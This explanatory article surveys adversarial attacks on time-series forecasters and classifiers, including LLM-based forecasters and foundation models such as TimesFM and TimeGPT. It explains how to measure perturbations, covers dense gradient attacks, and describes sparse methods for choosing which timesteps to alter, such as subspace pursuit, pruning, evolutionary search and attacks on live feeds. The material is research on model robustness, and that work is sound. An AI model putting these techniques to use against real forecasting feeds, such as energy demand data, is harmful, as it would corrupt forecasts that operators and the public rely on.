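# Sparse adversarial attacks on time series and the defences that examine the whole sequence

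## Adversarial perturbations of time series and how they are measured

A time series is a quantity recorded at successive moments, such as the electricity a city draws each hour, and a forecasting model predicts its next values from its recent ones. An adversarial attack on such a model is a small change to the recorded values, computed to make the prediction badly wrong. The attacker can change every value the model reads (a dense attack) or only a fraction of them (a sparse attack). The best-known attack methods are dense, and some detectors of adversarial inputs assume that the attacker altered the whole sequence. Whether a sparse attack evades these detectors has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on how one measures the size of the change and the damage it does.

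### The forecasting task and the models

The input window is the sequence of past timesteps that the model reads, x = (x₁, …, x_L), where a timestep is one position in time. The model f uses these L values to predict the next τ values, called the horizon. (Several papers write T for L.) *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a window of 96 values and a horizon of 48 in its tests, which for hourly data means predicting two days from the previous four. In live use the window slides forward as new values arrive, so each recorded value appears in many successive windows.

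A time-series classifier takes the same kind of window and returns a label, such as "normal" or "faulty" for a machine's vibration. Small crafted changes mislead these models too, according to the review of earlier attacks in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

A conventional forecaster learns from the history of the series it will predict. A time-series foundation model is pretrained on a large and varied dataset and can forecast a series it never saw in training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Google trained one such model, TimesFM, on 100 billion real-world time points and released it publicly. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out a limitation of TimesFM, which is that it forecasts each channel of a multi-sensor system separately, without modelling how the channels move together. Nixtla sells access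 to TimeGPT through an interface but keeps the model closed. Chronos sorts numerical values into bins and treats each bin as a token, much as a language model treats words.

Foundation models here also include language models adapted to forecasting. TimeLLM leaves a text-trained language model unchanged and adds a small module that converts the series into a form the language model can process. LLMTime uses a simpler method, writing the numbers out as digits and having a model such as GPT-4 continue the string.

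An attacker can download TimesFM and compute how its output responds to each input value. TimeGPT provides only its forecasts, and the binning in Chronos prevents the ordinary calculation of gradients even for someone who has the model.

### What the attacker adds, knows and wants

The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a vector with one entry per timestep, so that the model reads x + δ in place of x. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the resulting forecasts. The attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from its knowledge of the defence. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker on an energy forecaster who has black-box access to the model and understands how the detector works, but lacks the detector's calibrated settings.

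An untargeted attack pushes the forecast away from some reference sequence, in any direction. A targeted attack pulls it towards a sequence of the attacker's choosing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, write both as one problem:

maximise σ · ℒ( f(x + δ), y ) over all permitted δ

Here ℒ is a forecasting loss such as the mean squared error, y is the reference, and σ is +1 for an untargeted attack and −1 for a targeted one. The targets are distorted copies of the clean forecast. Multiplying the forecast by a negative number flips it, and adding an amount that grows with time makes it drift.

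For an untargeted attack on a forecasting model, Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues set y to the model's own forecast on the clean input, because the true future values do not exist yet. A researcher has the later values in the dataset, but giving them to the simulated attacker would provide information that no real attacker has. Someone attacking an image classifier, by contrast, can see what the picture shows and so knows the right label.

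With this substitution, the forecast equals the reference at δ = 0, so the squared error is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. A gradient-based attack that starts from the unaltered input therefore makes no progress. The attacker can instead start from a random non-zero δ or pick a target that differs from the clean forecast. Ma and colleagues changed the target in their white-box tests, aiming every forecast at the value 0.

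### Three ways to measure the size of a perturbation

Take a window of ten timesteps and the perturbation

δ = (0, 0, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, −0.4, 0, 0)

Suppose a perturbation changes two values in a series of ten timesteps, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed timesteps, so it is 2. The squared ℓ2 norm, or perturbation energy, is the sum of the squared changes, 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.4. If the same energy is spread evenly over all ten timesteps, each changes by about 0.158, so the ℓ0 norm rises to 10 and the ℓ∞ norm falls to 0.158. The two perturbations have equal energy but differ widely in the other two norms, so calling a perturbation "small" means little unless the norm is specified.

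Attackers most often work under an ℓ∞ limit alone. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single norm is too blunt for time series, where both the number of altered timesteps and the size of each alteration matter, and they impose two limits at once:

‖δ‖₀ ≤ rL and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The perturbation ratio r is the largest fraction of timesteps that the attacker may change, and the amplitude bound ε is the largest change allowed at any one of them. An attack with r = 1 is dense. In a window of L = 128 timesteps, an attacker with r = 0.25 may change 32. The perturbation's energy, which is the sum of the squared changes, is at most rLε². At equal ε, the maximum energy of this sparse attack is therefore a quarter of the dense attack's, and the sparse attack would need twice the amplitude to match it.

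Values of ε are hard to compare between papers. Liu and colleagues set ε at 2% of the mean of each dataset. Zhang and colleagues multiply a nominal ε by the variance of the input window, to treat series of different scales alike. As written, the rule doesn't quite achieve this, because variance grows with the square of the scale. Recording the same demand curve in kilowatts rather than megawatts would allow a change a thousand times larger relative to its values. Standardising the series beforehand removes the problem. Without that step, Zhang and colleagues' budgets are easier to compare between models on one dataset than between datasets.

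### How the dense attacks work

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is the simplest white-box attack. Close to x, the loss behaves roughly like a straight line:

ℒ(x + δ) ≈ ℒ(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Lδ_L

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises with each input value. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every entry has size ε and the same sign as its gradient. The attacker runs the model once, computes g, discards everything but the signs, and sets δ = ε · sign(g). For an untargeted attack with gradient (2.0, −0.01, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the result is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The middle timestep barely affects the loss and still moves as far as its neighbours. This makes FGSM dense by construction. As the formula stands in Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, only a timestep whose gradient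 is exactly zero stays where it was.

The straight-line approximation gets worse as δ grows, so the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of size α. After each step, it recomputes the gradient and clips the accumulated change at every timestep to the range from −ε to ε. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point inside that range. The random start helps the attack avoid poor local optima and lets an untargeted attack start when the reference is the model's own forecast. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD for 300 iterations with α = 0.05, projecting δ back onto their two limits each time. If the attacker has already chosen which timesteps may change, the projection only has to set δ to zero at the others and clip the remaining entries. The same algorithm is therefore a dense attack at r = 1 and a sparse attack at lower values of r.

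None of this works on TimeGPT, whose gradients the attacker cannot compute. For such cases Liu and colleagues devised Directional Gradient Approximation (DGA), which needs only queries:

1. Draw a target sequence of white noise with the mean and standard deviation of the input. A forecast that resembles it has lost the temporal pattern of the series.
2. Query the model on x and measure the loss between its forecast and the target.
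3. Add a small random signal θ to x, query again, and record the change in that loss, Δ.
4. Divide Δ by θ, timestep by timestep, to get an estimated gradient.
5. Keep only the signs, and move every timestep by ε.

Liu and colleagues print the last step with a plus sign, but their stated aim of bringing the forecast closer to the target requires a step against the estimated gradient. The estimate is also crude because Δ is a single number for the entire window. If the formula is taken literally, the attacker learns from the two queries only whether the random signal helped or hurt, and the attack then scales that signal to amplitude ε in whichever direction helps. Unlike a true gradient, this estimate doesn't show which timesteps matter most, and DGA moves all of them equally.

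DGA can still increase forecasting error considerably. On road traffic data from Istanbul, it raised the mean squared error of LLMTime with GPT-4 from 0.805 to 1.417, whereas random noise of the same intensity raised it to 0.883. The effect varies, though. On one set of hourly electricity transformer data, TimeGPT's error rose only from 0.059 to 0.060.

### Measuring the damage and the detection

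Three scores compare a forecast ŷ with the values y that later occurred. The sums run over the τ timesteps of the horizon, and ȳ is the mean of the true values:

MAE = (1/τ) Σ |y − ŷ|

MSE = (1/τ) Σ (y − ŷ)²

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

The mean absolute error (MAE) weights each error in proportion to its size, while the mean squared error (MSE) gives large errors extra weight. R² is 100% for a perfect forecast, 0% for one no better than the constant ȳ, and negative for anything worse. A successful untargeted attack raises MAE and MSE and lowers R². Zhang and colleagues also use a relative score for such attacks, the rise in error divided by the error on the clean input, so a value of 1 means the error doubled.

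Ma and colleagues ran the four attacks against TimesFM on hourly electricity consumption from Northern Illinois, all at the same perturbation scale:

| Input to TimesFM | MAE | MSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.257 | 0.182 | 77.4% |
| DGA (black-box) | 0.425 | 0.330 | 59.0% |
| FGSM (white-box) | 0.534 | 0.454 | 43.5% |
| BIM (white-box) | 0.651 | 0.628 | 21.8% |
| PGD (white-box) | 0.665 | 0.673 | 16.1% |

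Gradient access and iteration both make attacks much more effective. PGD's random start adds little beyond BIM here, perhaps because the fixed target of 0 already gave BIM a gradient to follow.

The evaluator computes these scores against the true future values, which the attacker never had. If the clean forecast was already wrong, a perturbation can therefore shift it a long way without changing its error, or even reduce the error. This matters for detection tests, because an adversarial input that does not increase the error is hardly a success for the attacker, even if the detector misses it.

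Detectors have two error rates: the false rejection rate (FRR), which is the share of benign inputs flagged as adversarial, and the false acceptance rate (FAR), which is the share of adversarial inputs passed as benign. A stricter threshold lowers the FAR but raises the FRR. A FAR is not very informative without its FRR, because a detector that flags every input has a FAR of zero. The FAR is also imprecise when the test set is small. With 100 adversarial windows, a single window changes it by one percentage point.

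### Why an attacker may reach only some timesteps

An energy forecaster takes data from smart meters, industrial control systems and third-party feeds, some of which its operator only partly trusts. Ma and colleagues point to solar inverters in the field with weaknesses that let outsiders alter or spoof their measurements. These weaknesses make tampering with a forecaster's inputs plausible, but they don't show that anyone has attacked a forecaster.

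Su and colleagues observe that once a forecaster's operator has recorded a value, it belongs to a fixed history that no one can revise for each new window. Attacks on a single image face no such constraint. Suppose an attacker controls an hourly feed for ten hours before the operator cuts off access. Those ten hours make up about 10% of a 96-hour window. They enter at the recent end, move back as new data arrive, and drop out four days later. The attacker cannot give one of those hours a high value in today's window and a low value in tomorrow's. Yet attacks that optimise δ separately for every window, the usual practice in the laboratory, tend to produce such contradictions, so their measured strength may overstate what tampering with a live feed could achieve.

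Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, base their threat model on a stream of this kind. Their attacker sees data as they arrive, can use only a recent buffer, and perturbs a limited fraction of timesteps. They call perturbing an entire sequence costly and often unrealistic, and Liu and Jiang, in *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting*, call it impractical. Both groups design sparse attacks, so they have a reason to hold this view. However, an intruder between the data store and the forecaster could rewrite the whole window before each query.

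An attacker with only partial access may still be able to alter every timestep. In the threat model of Shi and colleagues, the attacker controls or impersonates some of the smart meters. If the forecaster's input is the total for a whole district, a few corrupted meters can shift that total slightly at every timestep, which is a dense attack of low amplitude. An attack is sparse in time when the attacker has access only briefly, which produces one unbroken run of altered values, or has longer access but alters only a few timesteps, which the attacker can choose.

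## How a sparse attack chooses which timesteps to change

A sparse attacker makes two decisions: which timesteps to change, and by how much to change each one. Let k be the number of timesteps that the attacker may change (rL, rounded down) and S the set that the attacker picks. An untargeted attacker then solves

maximise ℒ( f(x + δ), y ) over S and δ

subject to |S| ≤ k, δ_t = 0 for every timestep outside S, and |δ_t| ≤ ε for every timestep in S

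The limit on |S| is the same as the earlier limit on the ℓ0 norm of δ. Optimisation researchers call this limit a cardinality constraint. Once S is fixed, PGD can find good values for δ, so the hard part is choosing S.

### Why the attacker cannot try every set

There are 96! / (10! · 86!), or about 11.3 trillion, ways to choose 10 timesteps from a window of 96. An attacker who tried a thousand sets per second, with one forecast per set, would need nearly 360 years to try them all. If each chosen timestep can move by either +ε or −ε, every set has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to try, and smaller changes are possible too.

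The attacker cannot settle the positions first and the values afterwards, because each choice depends on the other. Two neighbouring hours may affect the forecast in nearly the same way, so an attacker who has changed one gains little from changing the other. Changing another timestep may be useless on its own but help by cancelling a side effect of the first change.

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes its version of the problem as NP-hard, meaning no one knows an efficient method guaranteed to find the best answer in every case. The attacks below are all approximations. They differ in how they score a timestep, whether they can drop one they have already picked, and what they need from the model.

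### Ranking timesteps by gradient

The approach that needs the least computation uses a single gradient, as FGSM does. Under the same straight-line approximation, an FGSM step restricted to a set S raises the loss by ε times the sum of |g_t| over S, so the best set is the k timesteps with the largest |g_t|. For the gradient (2.0, −0.01, 0.5) and k = 1, the attacker changes only the first timestep and gets 2.0/2.51, or about 80%, of the gain FGSM would get from changing all three.

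This ranking is approximate because it treats the loss as linear. Forecasting losses such as squared error are curved, so the gradient at one timestep changes when the attacker alters another. If an untargeted attack needs a random start to escape the zero gradient at the unaltered input, the ranking also depends partly on that start.

A small example shows how the ranking can fail. Suppose a forecaster reads six timesteps and predicts three hours. The attacker may change two timesteps by at most 1 each, and wants to raise the first two predicted hours by 1 while leaving the third alone. Assume that the forecast responds linearly, with these effects:

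| Timestep raised by 1 | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1, 3 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The miss is the sum of squared differences between the shift the attacker wants and the shift the perturbation produces. With no perturbation, it is 1² + 1² + 0² = 2. The gradient of the miss has size 4 at timestep 5 and size 2 at timesteps 2 and 4, so ranking by gradient size selects timestep 5 and one of the other two, say timestep 2.

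Choosing one timestep at a time and adjusting the values after each choice leads to the same pair, timesteps 2 and 5. Timestep 5 is the best first choice because raising it by 2/3 cuts the miss to 0.67, while changing timestep 2 or 4 alone leaves a miss of 1. With timestep 2 added, the best change is to raise both timesteps by 0.5, which shifts the forecast by (1, 0.5, 0.5) and leaves a miss of 0.5. Raising timesteps 2 and 4 by 1 each would instead shift the forecast by (1, 1, 0) and leave a miss of zero.

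So the best single timestep isn't in the best pair. Changing timestep 5 also raises the third hour, and the attacker can avoid that side effect only by leaving timestep 5 alone. The best size for a change also depends on which other timesteps the attacker can change. For timestep 5, it is 0.67 on its own, 0.5 alongside timestep 2, and 0 when timesteps 2 and 4 are both available.

### Subspace pursuit and the Temporally Sparse Attack

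The one-at-a-time method in the example is gradient pursuit, which *Greedy methods, randomization approaches and multi-arm bandit algorithms for efficient sparsity-constrained optimization* describes. Each round adds the position with the largest gradient, then solves the problem again over all positions chosen so far, holding the rest at zero. The method never removes a position, so it cannot undo a bad early choice.

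Subspace pursuit can undo such mistakes. Dai and Milenkovic (2008), in *Subspace Pursuit for Compressive Sensing Signal Reconstruction*, developed it for a problem in signal processing: recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries, given that most of the entries are zero. Carried over to an attack, the algorithm starts with the k timesteps that have the largest gradients, fits the best values for them, and then repeats a loop:

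1. Recompute the gradient at the current perturbation and score every timestep by its size.
2. Add the k highest-scoring timesteps to the k already held, for up to 2k candidates.
3. Fit the best values for all the candidates together, with every other timestep at zero.
4. Keep the k candidates with the largest fitted changes and drop the others.
5. Fit the values again for the k survivors, and stop when the result no longer improves.

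In the example, the algorithm starts with changes of 0.5 each at timesteps 5 and 2. The forecast must still shift by (0, +0.5, −0.5), and only timestep 4 now has a non-zero gradient. Fitting timesteps 2, 4 and 5 together gives changes of 1, 1 and 0, so the algorithm drops timestep 5. This leaves timesteps 2 and 4, the best pair, after one round.

The same 2015 paper describes two close relatives, CoSaMP and GraSP, which add 2k new positions per round where subspace pursuit adds k. The candidate set can then reach 3k positions, as *Efficient Relaxed Gradient Support Pursuit for Sparsity Constrained Non-convex Optimization* (2019) notes. The original setting was linear with a squared error, like the example, so a standard least-squares formula gives the fitted values. A neural forecaster is non-linear, so that formula does not apply. In *Greedy Sparsity-Constrained Optimization*, Bahmani, Raj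 and Boufounos (2012) designed GraSP for cost functions of arbitrary form, for which each fit requires its own optimisation.

The signal-processing versions are guaranteed to find the right positions if different positions have clearly distinct effects on the measurements. A forecaster may not meet this condition. In a smooth hourly series, the values at 3 p.m. and 4 p.m. plausibly influence the forecast in much the same way, so an attack built on subspace pursuit may find a good set of timesteps but not the best one.

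Liu and Jiang applied this approach to forecasting in their Temporally Sparse Attack, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They formulate the attack as an optimisation problem with a cardinality constraint and solve it with a method based on subspace pursuit. They tested it on six forecasters built on language models or offered as foundation models: LLMTime with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa and Mistral, plus TimeGPT and TimeLLM. They report that changing 10% of the input was enough to degrade forecasts significantly across diverse datasets.

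The group's project page, *Attack LLMs in TS*, lists this attack among its black-box methods, and with black-box access the scoring step takes many queries. One way to score the timesteps of a 96-hour window is to change each one slightly in turn and request a new forecast. That takes 97 queries per round, including one for the unchanged input, before the attacker has fitted any values.

The estimate in DGA, the dense attack of Liu, Jiang and colleagues, takes only two queries but cannot rank timesteps. Averaging over many random signals with a suitable estimator would recover the ranking, but would take more queries.

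### Pruning a dense attack

An attacker with gradients can also work in the opposite direction, computing a dense perturbation first and then discarding most of it. Liu, Park and colleagues do this for forecasters that read several related series at once. Their attacker wants to distort the forecast of one series, such as a stock price, without touching that series' own history, and so alters a few of the others. Their deterministic attack has three steps:

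1. Run PGD on all the series, with a cap on the change to any single value, until it converges.
2. For each series, add up the absolute changes over the whole window.
3. Keep the κ series with the largest totals, and reset the others and the target series to their original values.

κ limits the number of series that can be altered, but an altered series may change at every timestep. Under the definition of a sparse attack used here, in which a timestep holds the values of all the series at one moment, this attack is dense in time. The attacker also specifies which steps of the forecast to distort, but this does not restrict which past values may change. An attacker could limit the number of timesteps instead by adding up the changes over all series at each timestep and keeping only the changes at the k timesteps with the largest totals.

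The probabilistic attack by Liu, Park and colleagues makes the selection random. For each series, the attacker learns the probability of altering it and the mean and variance of the noise to add if it is altered. The attacker can optimise the selection and the values together by gradient descent, whereas the deterministic attack prunes only after the values are final. Liu, Park and colleagues describe the random choice as covering both series and timesteps, but in their formula one random draw switches a whole series on or off.

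The limit also becomes looser, because the formula keeps only the *expected* number of altered series at or below κ, and a single draw can exceed it. The attacker can make violations rarer by aiming for a lower average, such as κ/2, which keeps at least half of the draws within the limit.

Liu, Park and colleagues tested both attacks on DeepVAR, a forecaster that outputs probabilities, with ten series per dataset. They scored it by weighted quantile loss, for which higher is worse. These are the results without any defence:

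| Limit κ | Electricity, deterministic | Electricity, probabilistic | Traffic, deterministic | Traffic, probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 | 0.219 | 0.243 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 1.032 | 0.464 | 0.408 |

On the electricity data, altering five other series roughly doubled the loss under the deterministic attack and tripled it under the probabilistic one. Liu, Park and colleagues conclude that the probabilistic attack is generally stronger, especially for small κ. On the traffic data, this holds only at the smallest values of κ, and at κ = 9 the deterministic attack does more damage. With one series altered, the deterministic attack slightly improved the traffic forecasts.

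Pruning keeps values that were chosen as part of the full dense perturbation, a weakness that subspace pursuit avoids. Pruning works in the six-timestep example because the best dense perturbation is already zero at timestep 5. But if we add a seventh timestep with the same effect as timestep 2, gradient descent from zero splits the change between the two, giving 0.5 to each and 1 to timestep 4. Pruning to two timesteps then leaves 1 at timestep 4 and 0.5 at timestep 2, so the first hour rises by only half the desired amount. Refitting the values would fix this, but if the change had been split among more timesteps, each share might have been too small for pruning to keep any of them.

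A tight amplitude bound can also make it hard to choose timesteps by the size of their changes. The dense attack may push most timesteps all the way to ±ε, which makes their changes equal in size. Some image attacks use a version of this method that prunes throughout the optimisation. *RLGPA* (2026), a paper on sparse image attacks, describes one such white-box attack, PGD₀, as iterative magnitude pruning.

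### Searching with forecasts alone

An attacker without gradients can search for positions and values together. *Targeted Attacks on Time Series Forecasting* (Chen, Dost and colleagues, 2023) introduced such an attack, called nVITA. The attacker sets n, the number of values to change. A candidate attack is a list of n triples, each made up of a timestep, a feature (one of the model's input series) and an amount to add. Two triples can change different features at the same timestep, so the attack alters at most n timesteps.

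The search uses differential evolution, an optimisation method that imitates natural selection. It begins with a population of random candidates, creates new ones by mutating and recombining them, and keeps a new candidate only if it scores well enough. The score is the mean squared error for an untargeted attack and the absolute error for a targeted one. Each candidate contains both positions and amounts, so the method can test values at a position before settling on it. Every candidate requires a new forecast.

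Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, measured how long this search takes for n = 1, which they call 1VITA. They note that it may need thousands of iterations to succeed often. For a small recurrent network, finding the single change took an average of about 3.5 seconds per window on German electricity data and up to 16 seconds on data from an oil-price fund. FGSM needed about 0.004 seconds, and BIM with 200 iterations about 2 seconds. The computing time for nVITA rises rapidly with n.

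The tests also show how much changing one value can affect a forecast. The scores below are root relative squared errors, equal to √(1 − R²), so a score above 1 is worse than always predicting the mean. All figures are for the same recurrent network at the largest amplitude bound tested.

| Dataset | Clean | One value changed (1VITA) | All values changed (FGSM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German electricity | 0.541 | 0.883 | 1.134 |
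| New Zealand temperatures | 0.318 | 0.419 | 1.015 |
| Dollar–yuan exchange rate | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| Oil fund | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.068 |

On the electricity data, changing one value added 58% as much error as FGSM added by changing every value. The figure was 14% on the temperature data, and changing one value in the oil data had no visible effect. Both attacks had the same amplitude bound, so FGSM used far more perturbation energy. Even so, the results suggest that the benefit of choosing timesteps well depends heavily on the series.

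Xiao and colleagues then tried to avoid the search. They ran 1VITA on 100 windows and trained a small neural network to predict, for a new window, which timestep 1VITA would change and by how much. The network needs no queries to the forecaster. It learned the amounts better than the timesteps. On the exchange-rate and oil data, it picked the same timestep as 1VITA at most 20% of the time.

The network trained to imitate the search sometimes did more damage than the search itself. On the temperature data at the smallest amplitude bound, it raised the recurrent network's error from 0.318 to 0.356, while 1VITA raised it only to 0.338. Differential evolution may have failed to find the best single change. The imitating network may also have made larger changes, because the method, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, adds the predicted amount without clipping it to the bound.

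The difficulty of this kind of search depends on what the model returns. *RLGPA* distinguishes image attacks that use the classifier's scores, such as the random search of Sparse-RS, from attacks that use only the winning label. A forecaster returns a number for every step of the horizon, so an attacker always has graded feedback. Time series classifiers may return less information, and *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* combines estimated gradients with a limit on the ℓ0 norm for that case.

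### Choosing a connected stretch

The attacks described so far can scatter their changes across the window. Researchers disagree about how noticeable scattered changes are to a person looking at a plot. Xiao and colleagues consider a few altered points less conspicuous than the sawtooth pattern that FGSM leaves along the whole curve. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, point out that a single altered value can stand out sharply on a plotted line, unlike a single altered pixel in an image.

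Gu and colleagues concentrate their attack, SFAttack, on a shapelet, a short stretch of a series that helps to tell one class from another. To find it, they compare each candidate stretch with every series in the dataset and split the dataset by whether each series contains a close match. They choose the candidate whose split best separates the classes, as measured by information gain. Choosing a shapelet requires labelled data but no access to the classifier. The attacker does this once per class, then uses the classifier's gradient to compute the changes.

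They support the choice with a theorem that, for the same ℓ2 size, perturbing the shapelet raises the classifier's loss more than perturbing the rest of the series. To a first approximation, the increase in loss from perturbing a region is the ℓ2 size of the perturbation times the ℓ2 norm of the gradient in that region. The claim therefore holds only if the classifier is more sensitive inside the shapelet than outside it. That is plausible for a classifier that has learned the distinguishing pattern, but the shapelet comes from the data alone, and a classifier may rely on other features.

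SFAttack is also not strictly sparse. Gu and colleagues perturb the timesteps outside the shapelet at 0.1 times the strength used inside it, so that the classifier cannot rely on unchanged parts of the series. Before further processing, this weaker part holds only about 1% of the perturbation energy, but nearly every timestep counts towards the ℓ0 norm. They then filter out the slow components of the perturbation because a shift in level is easy to see. Because the filter acts on the whole sequence, it would spread even a strictly local perturbation to other timesteps. In their tests on three classifiers, SFAttack matched the success rates of leading attacks with perturbations about 17.4% smaller in ℓ2 norm.

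*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack, TSEF, that concentrates its changes for a different reason. Some classifiers come with an explainer, a program that scores how important each input value was to the decision. For example, a doctor who receives an alarm from a heart monitor can check whether the explanation highlights a plausible part of the trace. TSEF aims to change the classification while keeping the explanation on a region the attacker has chosen. It assumes full access to both the classifier and the explainer.

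A dense attack makes this difficult. Let Ω be the chosen region and d the total number of input values, and suppose the attacker takes one FGSM-style step of size ε. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions,

expected importance outside Ω ≥ c · ε · (d − |Ω|)

where the constant c > 0 does not depend on d. Each outside value may attract only a little importance, but the total grows with the length of the input. For one series with a target region of 20 timesteps, lengthening the window from 100 to 200 raises the lower bound by a factor of 180/80, or 2.25. The result holds for a particular range of ε and says nothing about very small steps. It also doesn't prove that a sparse attack keeps the explanation in place, so TSEF has to optimise for that directly.

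TSEF first learns a mask that marks where in the window to make changes. It does this by suppressing parts of the input and looking for those whose removal moves the classification and the explanation closest to their targets. One penalty on the mask pulls the probability of marking each value towards a low preset rate. A second discourages differences between neighbouring timesteps, which favours connected stretches over isolated points. Neither penalty sets a hard limit on the number of timesteps that can be changed.

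The gradient that guides the mask would normally be larger wherever the signal is large, so the mask could favour a tall peak whether or not it matters to the classifier. Wang and colleagues therefore use only the sign of the gradient when updating the mask. The attacker then alters the frequencies of the signal inside the marked stretches, within the amplitude bound. The two stages rely on slightly different kinds of sensitivity, because removing a stretch may affect the classifier greatly even if a small change to it has little effect. In experiments across several datasets and explainers, Wang and colleagues found that stable explanations were a misleading sign of a robust classification.

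### Choosing while the data arrive

All these methods select timesteps from a complete window. An attacker on a live feed must decide whether to alter each value as it arrives, before seeing later ones. The attacker also cannot drop a poor choice in a following round, as subspace pursuit can, because they have already sent the false reading to the operator.

The attack of Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues acts when the model is highly confident and the expected prediction error is largest. This timing rule is similar to rules used against reinforcement-learning agents. In the researchers' experiments, the attack increased the prediction error by a factor of up to 2.42 while acting at fewer than 10% of timesteps.

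That percentage measures how often the attacker acts, which may differ from the fraction of values altered in any one window. If each action changes one recorded value and that value stays in the history, acting in one hour out of ten leaves nine or ten altered values in a typical 96-hour window. If the actions cluster in a single day, some windows contain many more altered values and others contain none.

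## How a few altered timesteps change a whole forecast

A sparse attack leaves most of the input window unchanged, yet it can change the forecast at every step of the horizon. One reason is that forecasting models tend to rely heavily on the latest values. The internal design of foundation models also spreads a local change, and these models normalize each window, which alters even the values the attacker left alone.

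### How the change spreads inside the model

A very simple forecaster might predict each value as 0.9 times the one before. To forecast 24 hours, it multiplies the last recorded value by 0.9, multiplies the result by 0.9 again, and so on. An attacker who raises the last recorded value by 1 raises the forecasts by 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, down to 0.08 at the 24th hour. Changing any other timestep doesn't affect the forecasts, so a dense attack with the same amplitude bound would do no more damage than this single change.

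The error spreads because the forecaster uses its earlier predictions as input for later ones, a process called autoregressive decoding. According to Zhang and colleagues, TimesFM, Chronos and TimeMoE decode this way. Three other foundation models, UniTS, Moirai and TabPFN-TS, predict the whole horizon in one pass.

Real forecasting models also use older values. Electricity demand follows a daily cycle, so a forecast for 3 p.m. tomorrow may depend heavily on the reading from 3 p.m. today. For such a series, an attacker may shift the forecast more by changing an older timestep than by changing the last one.

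TimesFM, UniTS and Moirai cut the window into patches, which are runs of consecutive timesteps, and convert each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the rest of the model works with. Each number in the token depends on all the values in the patch, so changing one value generally changes the whole token. With patches of 32 timesteps, a window of 128 becomes four tokens. An attacker who alters one timestep in each patch changes all four tokens by altering about 3% of the window, although each token may change only slightly.

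Transformer models then combine information across tokens through attention. The model scores how relevant each token is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' contents. If altering a token increases its weight, the others therefore get less. For example, four tokens with equal scores each have a weight of 0.25. Raising one score by 1 increases that token's weight to 0.475 and reduces the other three to 0.175 each, even though their data is unchanged. The model repeats this process in every layer.

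In a decoder-only model such as TimesFM, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so a change early in the window can affect every later token. A change in the last patch affects only the last token, but the model computes its next prediction from that token.

### How normalization alters the untouched values

Series come in very different units, so most forecasters rescale each window before reading it. Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, write the operation and its reversal as

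z_t = (x_t − a) / b and ŷ = b · ẑ + a

where the model reads z and predicts ẑ, and the offset a and the positive denominator b come from the window itself. In reversible instance normalization (RevIN), a is the window's mean and b its standard deviation. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) includes two further details, a learned rescaling after the normalization and a small constant that prevents division by zero. Neither matters for the argument here.

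Suppose a window holds 100 values with mean 0 and variance 1, and an attacker raises five of them by 3, choosing the five without regard to their values. The mean rises to 5 × 3 / 100 = 0.15. The average of the squares rises from 1 to about 1 + 5 × 9 / 100 = 1.45, so the variance is about 1.45 − 0.15² = 1.43 and the standard deviation about 1.19.

Without the attack, normalization would leave this window unchanged. After the attack, an untouched value of 2 enters the model as 1.55, a value of 0 as −0.13, and a value of −1 as −0.96. Only a value of exactly −0.77 would enter unchanged, so in practice all 95 untouched values are altered, and a perturbation that was sparse in the recorded data becomes dense in the model's input. The changes to these 95 values are small, though. Together they make up about 12% of the perturbation energy after normalization, on average, and the five raised values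 account for the rest. Normalization also weakens the attack slightly, because a value that the attacker raised from 0 to 3 enters as 2.39.

At the output, the model multiplies its prediction by the new standard deviation and adds the new mean. For a linear model, this undoes much of the side effect. If the model forms its prediction as a weighted sum with weights w_t, the final forecast is

ŷ = b · Σ w_t (x_t − a) / b + a = Σ w_t x_t + a (1 − Σ w_t)

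The denominator b cancels, and so does the offset a if the weights add up to 1, which leaves only the direct effect of the five altered values. If the weights add up to 0.8, the forecast shifts by an extra 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.

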